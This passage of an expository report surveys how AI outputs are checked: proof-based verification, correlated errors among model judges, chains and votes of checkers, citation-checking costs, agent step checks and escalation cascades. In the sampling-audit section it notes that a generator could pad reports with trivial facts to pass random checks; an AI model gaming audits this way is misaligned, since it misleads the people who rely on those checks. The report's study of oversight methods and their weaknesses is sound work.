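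Leip's project shows that others can close this gap and how much work it takes. On x86, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the usual system library and 14 in the simpler library in Anthropic's setting. Within about six weeks, Leip's team had a proof covering complete runs of one small x86 program. The proof assumes one specific model of processor and doesn't rule out a crash while the system library is starting up.

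Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that, now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications and models. An AI can write those too, but then the standard is no longer separate from the generator. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". That would show users the limits of coverage, since they might otherwise assume that a proof that software won't crash also rules out wrong answers.

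### Can proofs cover the physical world?

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, hope to extend formal checks from programs to the effects AI systems have on the world. Their approach combines a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions; a safety specification, which defines what must not happen; and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

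Suppose an AI designs a controller for a water tank that must never reach 80 °C. The controller reads the temperature once a minute and turns the heater on only if the reading is below 78 °C. The world model assumes that the heater raises the temperature by at most 1 °C a minute and that the water doesn't warm up when the heater is off. Under these assumptions, a tank that starts below 79 °C stays below 79 °C. The heater runs only after a reading below 78 °C, and it can add at most one degree before the next reading.

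The proof is correct, but a real heater might have a switch that sticks in the "on" position. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues more generally that proofs about the physical world can at best concern rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, because the world contains far more detail than anyone can model or measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework already allows for part of this objection. The world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification in question, and it can be deliberately conservative. If the real heater warms the water by 0.6 °C a minute, a model that allows up to 1 °C a minute covers it with a margin. The engineers could also model a switch that sometimes sticks, and prove a limit on the probability of overheating instead of ruling it out.

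A cautious model can still leave out something that nobody thought of. The overall risk satisfies

P(violation) ≤ ε + δ

where ε is the limit the verifier has proved, assuming that the world model is adequate, and δ is the probability that it isn't. If ε is one in a million but the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of missing something important, the formula guarantees only that the risk is no more than about one in a hundred. Better proofs can reduce ε, but only evidence about the world can reduce δ.

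The proofs about Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries show that AI has made the verifier's part of this plan much more realistic since 2024. These proofs are weaker evidence that anyone can build adequate world models. Engineers design computers to behave predictably and document them in detail, yet the proofs about lean-zip relied on a runtime with a serious bug, and Leip's proof needed a list of assumptions about one machine. A human body or an economy is probably harder to model, because neither comes with such documentation.

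The approach therefore looks most promising for equipment such as the tank, whose behaviour engineers can measure and limit. They can test a model of a heater in an afternoon by running the heater. Testing a model of how a new drug affects patients takes clinical trials, so a quick proof that the drug is safe would still depend on the trials it was supposed to replace.

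## Do several imperfect checks add up to a good one?

When no single check is good enough, a user can combine several. An output passes a majority vote if more than half of the checkers accept it, and passes a chain only if all of them do. Suppose three checkers review 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct. Each checker has a true-accept rate of 95% and a false-accept rate of 30%, and their errors are independent.

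| Rule | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
| Majority of three | 794 | 43 | 94.8% |
| All three must accept | 686 | 5 | 99.2% |

The vote accepts fewer wrong outputs than a single checker and rejects fewer correct ones. The chain stops far more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. With either method, adding checkers quickly reduces the number of errors accepted. A majority of nine would accept about 20 of the 200 wrong outputs, and a chain of five would probably accept one or none. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters decide independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

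### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers hoped for this kind of gain long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. The method works well only if separate teams rarely make the same mistake.

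The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

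Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but this happened on 1,255. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed each affected programs from both universities.

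Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded that, for this one program, voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but it did not call the method useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

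In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

The most common fault was in the test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller one may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie on a circle of radius 13 but fit inside one of radius 5. This fault appeared in programs in all three languages.

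Taking the majority of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Most of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and so contributed 218 of the 387. The published counts suggest that another 157 came from 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting removed nearly all of the bad program's failures but reduced the shared ones only from 157 to 131, because 31% of the possible trios contain at least two of those 18 programs.

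Using only OpenAI's Codex would have worked better than voting, because the 11 Codex programs that passed the first tests never failed on the million inputs. But nobody could have known this in advance, and finding it out required comparing the programs with a trusted one.

### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a vote among language models is worth. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" contradicts "The man is asleep" but neither implies nor contradicts "The man is famous". Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated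 their most common label as the right answer.

The formula that Xin applied to groups of answers also gives a panel's effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would be equally informative. It comes from the variance of an average. Score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and let v be the variance of each score. If the errors are independent, the sum of k scores has variance kv. If every two judges have an error correlation of r, each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds rv to this. Dividing the total by k² gives the variance of the average score:

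v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On the first dataset, the mean correlation between the judges' errors (r) was 0.391, so the number of effective votes from nine judges was n = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Five judges already provide about 1.95, and no number of similar judges can provide more than 1/r, or 2.56.

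| Dataset | Panel's accuracy | Expected if independent | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

The panel did no better than its best member on MNLI, allowing for chance, and did worse on the other datasets. Finding the best member requires labelled examples, so a user without any might still prefer the panel. But removing a judge slightly improved the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of the nine cases.

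Agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

Human annotators had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, but the comparison with the models favours them. Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten labels per item from the 100 available. The answer key was the most common of those 100 labels, so the annotators as a group could not be wrong. Some of the models' errors are also debatable. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer.

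Part of the correlation may arise because some items are hard for every model. The expected accuracy of 94% allows for difficulty, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and the items that are hard for models may not be the ones people disagree on. The cause of the correlation makes little difference to a user who relies on the vote.

More sophisticated ways of counting the votes barely helped. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy, even when Kohli used correct answers to set the judges' weights. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number on MNLI fell to 1.94.

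### Why errors survive a chain of checks

A single rejection in a chain is enough to stop an error, which may make a chain look safer than a vote, but each further check tends to achieve less. Han explains that the first check removes mostly the obvious errors, so the errors that reach the second are more convincing, and those that reach the third are more convincing still.

In Han's example, half of the outputs are correct and every check accepts all of those. Each check on its own would accept 30% of the wrong ones, and any two checks' verdicts on a wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. Han represents the variation between errors with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With these numbers, a check that comes after j others accepts this share of the errors that reach it:

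(0.7 + j) / (2.33 + j)

The table follows 1,000 wrong outputs through the chain.

| Check | Share of arriving errors accepted | Errors left | Errors left if the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 300 | 300 |
| Second | 51% | 153 | 90 |
| Third | 62% | 95 | 27 |
| Fourth | 69% | 66 | 8 |
| Fifth | 74% | 49 | 2 |

Since 1,000 correct outputs also pass, 99.8% of the accepted outputs would be correct if the checks were independent. With the correlated checks, only 95.3% are correct, so errors are about 20 times as common as the user expects. The user estimated the accuracy of a single check correctly but wrongly assumed that the later checks would work equally well.

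A blind spot limits what even an endless chain can achieve. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, and s the share of wrong outputs that every check in the chain accepts. At best, further checks remove all the other errors and keep all the correct outputs, so the share of accepted outputs that are correct can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

Of the 1,000 outputs described at the start of the report, 200 were wrong, and the checker's blind spot covered 53 of those. Repeating the check, no matter how many times, could raise reliability from 93% to at most 800/853, or about 94%.

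This ceiling is hard to measure. Han simulated one checker that always accepts the same tenth of the errors and another that accepts those errors 97% of the time. In Han's example, the first has a ceiling of 91%, while the second has none because repeating the check eventually removes more errors. The two were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts per error but distinguishable with 50. The correlation is much easier to estimate, and two verdicts per error can be enough.

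Extra checks can also do harm if they reject correct outputs. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct outputs on average, but some correct outputs look odd and are much more likely to fail. Five checks let through 181 of 1,000 correct outputs and 49 of 1,000 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted outputs are correct. After 20 checks, only 62% are. The later checks reject a larger share of the remaining correct outputs than of the remaining errors, because few correct outputs are convincing enough to pass every time and the errors still left are the most convincing ones.

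All of these figures come from a mathematical model, and Han has tested the methods only on synthetic data. The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement of a real generator and checker. The mathematical model also treats all checks as interchangeable, which fits repeated judgments by one AI model better than a chain of a test, an AI model and a person.

### Giving better checkers more weight

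An ordinary vote gives a poor checker as much influence as a good one. This can do harm even when errors are independent. If three judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. The best rule for independent judges gives each one a weight of

ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is the judge's accuracy. The good judge gets 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the two weak judges can't outvote the good one. Six weak judges who all agreed could.

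*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open-weight checkers assessed them. Some checkers were ordinary model judges and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. Weaver then selected the answer most likely to be correct according to their weighted verdicts.

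| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect checker | 91.9% |

Much of Weaver's advantage came from preparing the checkers' scores before combining them. Setting the acceptance threshold using labels for about 1% of the questions, instead of fixing it at 0.5, raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.5%. In a separate comparison, removing checkers that accepted almost everything or almost nothing raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

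Weaver estimates the checkers' accuracy mainly from how often they agree, so it needs few labels. Suppose three checkers with independent errors are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. The first two agree on 74% of answers, because both are right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. The first and third agree on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. If g₁₂ is the rate at which the first two agree, and so on, the first checker's accuracy a₁ satisfies

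(2a₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

The right side is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and a₁ is 90%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers and assumes only that the checkers are better than chance.

It also assumes independent errors, and its estimates can be badly wrong when errors are shared. If the second and third checkers share some errors and agree on 62% of answers instead of 56%, the method estimates the first checker's accuracy at 78% and the second's at 92%. The less accurate checker then gets more weight, because the method can't distinguish agreement due to shared errors from agreement due to accuracy. A related method made Kohli's panel slightly worse on MNLI.

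Weaver may have succeeded where Kohli's methods failed because its checkers differed more in accuracy. They varied by up to 37.5 points, so there was much to gain from weighting them, whereas Kohli's judges all had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI. Weaver's task was also easier in one respect, because it only had to choose among answers to the same question, so it didn't matter if a checker was too lenient towards all of them.

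Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.03 between their larger checkers' scores, but the formula for effective votes needs the correlation between errors, so this figure can't be used in it. Two checkers that both recognise correct answers should give correlated scores, so a figure near zero may partly reflect noise. The researchers also found that each added checker helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

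Weights aren't always necessary. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge product claims, such as whether a description supports the colour "silver". Each model used three prompts, giving 21 votes per claim. The votes' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The unweighted majority still matched the reference labels 95.0% of the time, and no single combination of model and prompt did better.

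That comparison favours the panel, because 89% of the reference labels were original machine-generated labels that the researchers accepted because the panel agreed with them. An expert who audited 400 of these labels overturned 3%, and none of the 100 on which the panel was unanimous. The panel's labels therefore seem good, but its advantage over the best single judge is less certain.

### Which mixtures help most?

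Adding nine more models of the same kind to Kohli's panel of nine would raise the effective number of votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 2.35. Adding one equally accurate checker with unrelated errors could raise it to 3.18, because an independent checker can contribute a full effective vote. To reach 3.18, the new checker would need about 31% of the total weight. With an ordinary vote, one of ten, it would raise the number to only about 2.6.

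Using another model is not a reliable way to find such a checker. In Kohli's panel, the mean error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Scarinci and colleagues found that mixing families helped modestly. Three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. This accuracy difference doesn't show how much the correlation fell.

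Han recommends changing the source of evidence as well, for example by adding a tool that can look up or calculate the answer. This should help more, because a calculator doesn't repeat a model's misreading of a graph unless someone gives it the misread numbers. Consistent with this, Mei and Douglas's combination of mechanical checks and model reviews accepted far fewer faulty statements than GPT-5.5 alone, although its extra model review may explain part of the gain.

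Neither Han nor Mei and Douglas measured how strongly the errors of different kinds of checker are correlated on real outputs. Kohli leaves open whether a panel of people and models would do better than models alone. The members of such a panel would also need to work separately, since developers who started from a model's code review mostly looked at the parts of the code it had flagged.

Knight and Leveson suggest deliberately guarding against shared failures instead of hoping that separate checkers will differ. Hardware engineers look for failures that could affect every copy of a component, then change the design to prevent them. Someone checking AI-written geometry code could similarly list the special cases that programmers and models tend to miss, such as three points in a line, and write a test for each. These tests would cover only the faults that somebody thinks of.

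A user can also measure the overlap between two checks directly by running the second on wrong outputs that the first has accepted. Suppose the second check accepts 10% of all wrong outputs but 60% of those the first accepted. Used after the first check, it would remove only 40% of the remaining errors, compared with 90% of wrong outputs overall. If the first check is good, this measurement requires many known errors. For example, if the first check accepts 5% of wrong outputs, a collection of 200 would leave only about ten for testing the second, too few for a precise estimate.

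## What do checks cost, and how should a limited budget be spent?

Collecting known errors is expensive, and running the checks takes money and time too. Few studies compare the accuracy and price of very different checks on the same outputs. Studies of citation checking are an exception, because either a database lookup or a language model can catch a false citation.

### Catching false citations

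In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested both kinds of check on 2,526 real and false references. They recount that the company GPTZero found fabricated citations that peer reviewers had missed in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Most of the false references are altered versions of real ones, for instance with the authors swapped. Others came from language models or from published papers. The errors are of 14 types, grouped into three tiers by how much work a person needs to find them.

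| Tier | What a person has to do | Types of error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Look up one detail, or just read the reference | DOI that leads nowhere; invented venue; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; date in the future |
| Medium | Compare several details with the record | Invented title with real authors; wrong venue; wrong authors; preprint presented as a conference paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; missing co-authors |
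| Hard | Search several sources or spot a near-duplicate | Title wrong by a word or two; realistic but entirely invented paper; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

A DOI is a permanent identifier that leads to a publication's official record. Of 72 false references from documented incidents, 40 were realistic but entirely invented.

The simplest check, a DOI lookup, tests whether the DOI resolves and applies a few basic rules, such as rejecting future dates. The free program bibtex-updater searches several databases and compares the reference's title, authors, year and venue with those of the best match. The language models answered from memory, except in the last row of the next table, where GPT-5.1 could search databases. The share of false references flagged is 100% minus the false-accept rate, and the share of real ones flagged is 100% minus the true-accept rate.

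| Method | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Coverage | Price per 1,000 | Typical time for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 100% | Almost nothing | 1.0 s |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 86% | Almost nothing | 2.4 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 97% | $3.30 | 11.0 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 98% | $3.00 | 7.3 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 100% | $5.00 | 2.4 s |
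| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 100% | $1.55 | 2.0 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 100% | $0.25 | 7.4 s |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 100% | $5.61 | 9.2 s |

The prices are estimates, and the times come from several separate runs. All the models now have successors. Reizinger wrote bibtex-updater, and its development overlapped with the test's, so its results probably make it look better than it is.

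Even so, the cheap lookup flagged nearly as many false references as GPT-5.1 did, and wrongly flagged only an eighth as many real ones. The two checks also missed different errors.

| Type of error | Flagged by bibtex-updater | Flagged by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong authors | 98.5% | 44.8% |
| Title wrong by a word or two | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Wrong venue | 44.7% | 85.1% |
| Invented venue | 43.6% | 100% |

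The lookup does best on exact details that a model may not remember. It often can't confirm a venue, and these scores count undecided references as accepted. Some of GPT-5.1's successes come from flagging references indiscriminately, since it also flagged 41% of the real ones. The DOI lookup misses far more errors than either, because a reference to "Attention Is All You Want" passes if it has the DOI of the real paper, "Attention Is All You Need". The DOI lookup flagged 57% of the easy errors, 12% of the medium ones and 9% of the hard ones.

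Lookups also have no training cutoff. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of the real references, apparently because it didn't recognise them. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, however, did about as well as on older papers. But a lookup depends on its records matching the way a field writes references. On biomedical papers, bibtex-updater returned a verdict on only 29% of the real references.

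Database access alone doesn't make a model reliable at checking references. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger reproduced the effect with simple title matching on three databases. When they flagged every reference missing from at least one database, they wrongly flagged 73% of real references. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced this to 5%. It also reduced the share of false references caught from 84% to 25%, because many altered references keep a real title and so still match.

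### False alarms can cost more than the checker

More than half of the references in that test were false, but the share in papers submitted to a conference might be about 2%. The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them false, assuming that a person spends two minutes on each flagged reference.

| Method | Fee | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Human time |
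|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | Almost nothing | 16 | 50 | 2.2 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3.30 | 10 | 49 | 2.0 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 18 | 158 | 5.9 hours |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.55 | 17 | 403 | 14.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.25 | 18 | 688 | 23.5 hours |

Choosing DeepSeek-V3.2 over Sonnet would save $2.75 in fees and add nearly 18 hours of work. A conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each would have 500,000 references to check. Checking them with Sonnet would cost about $1,500 in fees, but even bibtex-updater would wrongly flag about 25,000 real references.

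Sonnet catches about nine more false references than Gemini but wrongly flags about 109 more real ones, so it is the better choice if missing a false reference is more than about 12 times as bad as investigating a false alarm. The ranking also depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a false citation, and conferences haven't agreed on this.

A checker's measured error rates may become out of date. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran Opus 4.7 with the same prompt and settings in May and September 2026. The share of false references it flagged rose from 75% to 91%, and the share of real references it wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 15%. They attribute the difference to changes in the hosted service behind the model's name. Someone who relies on such a service has to keep incurring what Qian and Ge call "trust cost".

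### Checks inside an agent's task

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a mistake in one can spoil later ones. Checking every step would catch more mistakes but could cost more than the task itself. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several common checks, including self-criticism, criticism by a larger model, votes among several answers, and debates between models. In the most extreme cases, a single check raised latency by 28.9 times and cost by 53.2 times.

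Those ratios are high partly because the generator had only 8 billion parameters, while one of the checks used a model with 70 billion. The same checks would produce lower ratios with a large generator. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports more typical figures for agents that handled airline and shopping requests. Agents with a check before each action processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as agents without one, though part of the increase came from an added planning step. At the low end, *AgentLoop* (2026) describes a light structured check that took 0.13 to 0.32 seconds per request, or 0.4% to 3.6% of the total time.

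A more expensive check isn't always better. One method samples several answers and has a model write a new answer based on them. A cheaper version has the model choose one of the sampled answers. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, Ro and colleagues' generator was right 74.5% of the time without a check. Accuracy fell to 68.0% when the model wrote a new answer and rose to 76.0% when it chose one.

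To find out where checks matter most, one study introduced faults at individual steps in more than 100 workflows and measured the damage to the final result. Faults in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most, because a misunderstood instruction can affect everything after it. Among the steps in between, those that combined the most inputs were the most vulnerable. The study's rule is to place checks in that order until the budget runs out.

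Suppose an agent writes a market report in six steps. It interprets the request, searches three sources, combines the findings and writes the report. A user who can afford three checks should check the written report, the interpretation of the request and the combined findings, and leave the searches unchecked.

The agent can keep working while a check runs. Ro and colleagues' system, Sherlock, starts the next steps during the check and discards that work if the check changes the result substantially. If a check leaves the output unchanged 80% of the time and the agent does 10p of further work while waiting, the expected waste is 2p. Working ahead reduced the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks. It is suitable only for steps the agent can undo, so not for sending an email.

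### Checking part of an output

Someone without time to check a whole report can check a random sample of its claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much such a partial audit shows.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a person checks 5. The first claim checked is true with probability 38/40. If it is, 37 of the remaining 39 are true, so the second is true with probability 37/39, and so on. The probability that all five are true is

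38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 = 0.763

The report therefore passes 76% of the time. Most of the numbers cancel, which leaves (35 × 34) / (40 × 39). With b checks instead of 5, the probability of a pass is

(40 − b)(39 − b) / (40 × 39)

To halve the chance of missing both errors to 38.1%, the person has to do 16 checks, more than three times as much work. Fifteen checks leave the chance at 38.5%, and 16 reduce it to 35.4%. Reducing it below 5% takes 31 checks.

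A pass is correspondingly weak evidence. If half of all such reports have no false claims and the other half have two, passing five checks raises the probability that a report has no false claims from 50% to only 57%, and passing 16 raises it to 74%.

If the number of checks is fixed, adding true claims to a report that contains false ones makes it more likely to pass. With 2 false claims and 5 checks, a report with 10 claims passes 22% of the time, and one with 80 claims passes 88% of the time. To be at least 80% sure that a passing report has no errors, a person must check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. A generator could exploit this by padding its reports with trivial facts.

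These figures assume that the person judges every checked claim correctly. If they have an independent 30% chance of accepting each false claim they check, the report with 40 claims passes about 83% of the time instead of 76%.

Random checks are better at measuring a generator's error rate than at showing that a single report is free of errors. If a company checks 5 random claims in each of 100 reports like this one, it will find about 25 false claims among 500, which is enough to estimate the error rate at 5%, give or take about two percentage points. A reader who has to rely on one particular report would do better to check the claims that matter most, although those results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

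### Escalating when a cheap check is unsure

Another way to save money is to run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only when the first result is uncertain. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this on the task of choosing the better of two answers. The cheap judge was JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each option but no explanation. The expensive judge was GPT-6 Astra.

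| Judge | Fee per 1,000 verdicts | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.04 | 0.15 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

If JEV's confidence was below a threshold, the system passed the pair to GPT-6. The researchers fixed the threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs. The system passed 31% of them to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee.

The savings depend on how hard the work is. On 570 pairs from two new sources, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the fee.

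The main weakness is that confident errors are never escalated. Depending on the dataset, JEV was at least 90% confident in 12 to 21% of its errors on pairs. Suppose a cheap judge gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and is confident in 15 of those. A perfect second judge could correct the other 85 but would never receive those 15. Adding another cheap judge may not help. Li and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

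JEV's confidence was also a less reliable sign that its verdict was correct when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. In the citation test, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B typically reported 95% confidence whether they were right or wrong, so no confidence threshold could have separated their correct verdicts from their wrong ones.

A lack of evidence can be a better reason to escalate than a model's stated doubt. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger passed a reference to Sonnet 4.6, with access to search tools, only when bibtex-updater couldn't settle it from the databases. bibtex-updater settled 882 of 1,119 references by itself. Together, bibtex-updater and Sonnet flagged 99.0% of false references and 3.7% of real ones, counting references that neither could settle as flagged. At the price they estimate for Sonnet with a lookup tool, escalating a fifth of 1,000 references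 would cost about $2.80, slightly less than asking Sonnet about all 1,000 without tools. The caveat about bibtex-updater's flattering results applies here too.

Some systems keep only verdicts above a confidence threshold, which they set using labelled examples to guarantee a minimum level of agreement with human judges. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested how often a series of three models reached that minimum. With the best method, the models did so in 95%, 93%, 79% and 52% of runs on four datasets. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found in simulations that confidence tracks human agreement less well as the number of candidate answers grows, which makes such guarantees harder to meet.

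Users can reduce the risk by testing the threshold on their own work and leaving a margin for chance. In Li and colleagues' study, doing this with about 100 labelled examples lowered the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Users can also send a random sample of the confident verdicts to the stronger judge to estimate how common confident errors are, though this will catch only a few of them.

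### A rule for choosing checks

How much to escalate depends on what errors and checks cost. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a system in which a small model answers first, a larger model takes over if the first is unsure, and a person handles the cases that remain too uncertain. They choose the thresholds that minimise

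P(wrong answer released) + λ₁ × computing cost + λ₂ × P(handover to a person)

where λ₁ and λ₂ express how much computing and human work matter compared with errors. The underlying idea, that a program should decline to answer when it is too uncertain, goes back to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957.

Their formula doesn't explicitly include delay or correct outputs that a check rejects. For a single check on outputs that a user would otherwise release, a simple rule that does is to run the check if

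(1 − p)(1 − α)L > p(1 − β)R + c + d

As before, p is the share of outputs that are correct, α is the false-accept rate and β is the true-accept rate. L is the extra loss from releasing a wrong output instead of catching it, R is the cost of rejecting a correct output, c is the cost of running the check and d is the cost of the delay. The left side is the loss the check prevents on an average output, and the right side is what the check costs. The figures in the two examples below are invented.

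An online shop has an AI write 1,000 product descriptions, of which 900 are correct. A wrong description costs £2 in complaints, and rejecting a correct one costs 50p because someone has to look at it. Publishing an hour later costs nothing. A model judge that accepts 95% of correct descriptions and 30% of wrong ones catches 70 errors, which saves £140. It also rejects 45 correct descriptions, which costs £22.50, and its fee is £10, so the shop should use it. Having a person read every description for two minutes at £15 an hour would cost £500, and even a perfect reader would save only £200.

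A bank has an AI write 1,000 changes to its payment software, of which 950 are correct. Each faulty change it releases costs £1 million, and each correct change that a check rejects costs £300 in extra work. The bank's automated tests accept 931 of the correct changes and 10 of the 50 faulty ones. The tests are worth running because they prevent £40 million in losses, while their 19 false rejections cost £5,700.

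The bank must still decide whether passing the tests is enough. If a correct change is worth V, Bańka and Chudziak's calculation is that releasing it is justified only if the probability that it is correct is at least

L / (V + L)

If each correct change is worth £8,000, the bank needs to be 99.2% sure that a change is correct before releasing it. Only 98.9% of the changes that pass the tests are correct, so the bank shouldn't release them yet.

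Suppose an expert review rejects 5 of the 10 remaining faulty changes and 47 of the 931 correct ones. Each review costs £200, plus £100 for a day's delay. Reviewing all 941 changes costs about £296,000, including the cost of false rejections, and prevents £5 million in losses. Of the 889 changes that also pass the review, 99.4% are correct, so the bank can release them. The calculation uses the reviewer's error rate on faults that had already passed the tests, not on all faults.

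The cost of delay can reverse the decision. If the changes are urgent security fixes worth £50,000 each, the bank needs to be only 95.2% sure of a fix before releasing it, and the tests already provide that confidence. If each day's delay also costs £10,000 per fix, waiting for the reviews would cost £9.4 million but prevent only £5 million in losses. The bank should then release the fixes as soon as they pass the tests and have the expert review them afterwards.
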